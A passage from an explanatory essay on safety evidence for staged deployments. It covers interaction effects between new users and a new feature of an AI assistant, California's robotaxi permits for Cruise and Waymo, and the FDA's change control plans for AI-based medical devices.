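| Old users, new feature | 47 | The rate is probably between 22 and 40 per million |
| New users, new feature | No data | The rate would be about 34 per million if the changes did not interact |

"The assistant is safe for new users, and the new feature is safe" would be a misleading summary of this evidence, because most readers would take it to cover new users using the new feature.

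An assumption of no interaction should come with a reason, such as evidence that the two changes never affect the same session. The safety case should also state how large an interaction would overturn its conclusion. If the highest acceptable rate is 45 per million, a forecast of 34 leaves room for an interaction of 11. The assistant's actual interaction is 26, so its rate would exceed the limit.

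To rule out an interaction of 11, the developer would need about 7 million sessions in each of the four cells, even if the true interaction were zero. It could instead test the combination directly. If the true rate were 34, between 2 and 3 million sessions with both changes would probably be enough to show that the rate was below 45. A developer that only wants to show that the combination is safe therefore needs less data than one that also wants to know why.

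The claim should also give the dates, the volume, the model version and how the developer detected incidents. When one of these changes, the developer needs new evidence or an argument that the old evidence still applies.

### Driverless-car permits

OpenAI released dots in stages, by price plan and region, but added features at some of the same stages. California's robotaxi rules separate the axes more formally. The DMV decides where and in what conditions driverless cars may operate, and the CPUC licenses companies to charge passengers.

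In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, the state's first permit for paid rides without a driver. The permit let 30 cars operate on selected streets in San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, except in severe weather. Regulators could have relaxed each of those limits separately.

In August 2023, regulators relaxed several limits at once. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers throughout the city, at any hour and at up to 35 miles per hour, with no limit on the number of cars. San Francisco's transport agencies had asked for a gradual expansion that would keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and add to the fleet in fixed increments. The CPUC replied that its rules did not prescribe any particular order and that the DMV was responsible for driving conditions.

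The change was smaller in practice than on paper, because Cruise was already giving free driverless rides across the city at all hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) similarly argues that the city would have to explain why charging fares would by itself expand the service. Fares might do so by giving a company a reason to run more cars.

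The city calculated that Cruise's cars had more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The CPUC rejected the analysis because it covered only six months and about 790,000 miles, and did not adjust for the type of road. Three of the four crashes had also happened with a safety driver in the car. The CPUC declined to open the next phase of its programme, in which parties could raise the question of an environmental review, writing that "we need the data this step will generate". Expanding to collect data can be reasonable, but the data would have been clearer if paid service had expanded to new streets and new hours at different times.

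A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Other incidents around the same time seemed to have little in common. Tech Brew (2023) lists a car that drove into wet concrete, several that stalled when a festival overloaded the wireless network, and one that reportedly collided with a vehicle running a red light. The DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night (Fortune, *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half*, 2023). This was a sensible way to limit harm during an investigation, but it would tend to reduce incidents of every kind, so a fall in the total would not have shown which problem mattered most. In October California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company grounded all its driverless cars (Hull and Welch, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

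Waymo's permission to carry paying passengers has grown in smaller steps:

| CPUC approval | What it covered |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José |
| August 2026 | Much more of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai |

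The latest approval combines two axes, area and vehicle. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its other operating conditions had not changed and applied equally to the Ojai and to its existing Jaguar. Waymo does not have to change both axes at once, and the company said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). If Waymo used only the Ojai in San Diego and only the Jaguar in San Francisco, it could not tell whether worse results in one city came from the city or the vehicle. Running both vehicles in both cities would cover all four combinations of city and vehicle.

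Separate limits make it easier to stop one part of a deployment without stopping the rest. The DMV's November 2026 order against Waymo covered only freeways, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports, so rides on ordinary streets continued.

The same case shows how hard it is to decide when to restart. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, issued a recall and resumed later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. The DMV now wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter mentions no timeline and no numerical standard, such as a number of miles without an incursion, which would have been useful in May.

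### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for the assistant's table of rates. A law passed in 2022 lets it authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance, so the manufacturer does not need a new application for each one. Under the FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their impact.

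In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommends that the impact assessment compare the unchanged device to the device with each change alone, discuss how the changes affect one another, and describe their combined effect. For two changes, these cases form the four cells of a factorial design. The FDA also advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes, which keeps the number of combinations manageable.

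Manufacturers should set the pass mark for each change before testing it. If a change fails, they should record the failure and not make the change. They may test again only if they find that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. This rule is similar to the assistant's stopping rule, but it applies before release.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a manufacturer allows each update to lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each pass the test and together lower accuracy by five points.

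These plans do not cover most expansions to a new audience. The FDA generally expects a device to keep the same approved uses, though a plan may cover improvements for a particular group of patients within the population the device already serves. A manufacturer that wants to reach a new kind of patient will therefore usually need a separate application, which keeps that change apart from planned software updates.

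The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer could discuss interactions without testing every combination. But testing combinations is often easier for medical software than for an assistant. A manufacturer can run every version of a program that reads scans on the same stored images, without affecting any patient. An assistant's developer can also replay old requests, but can't learn from this how a newcomer would have responded to a different answer.
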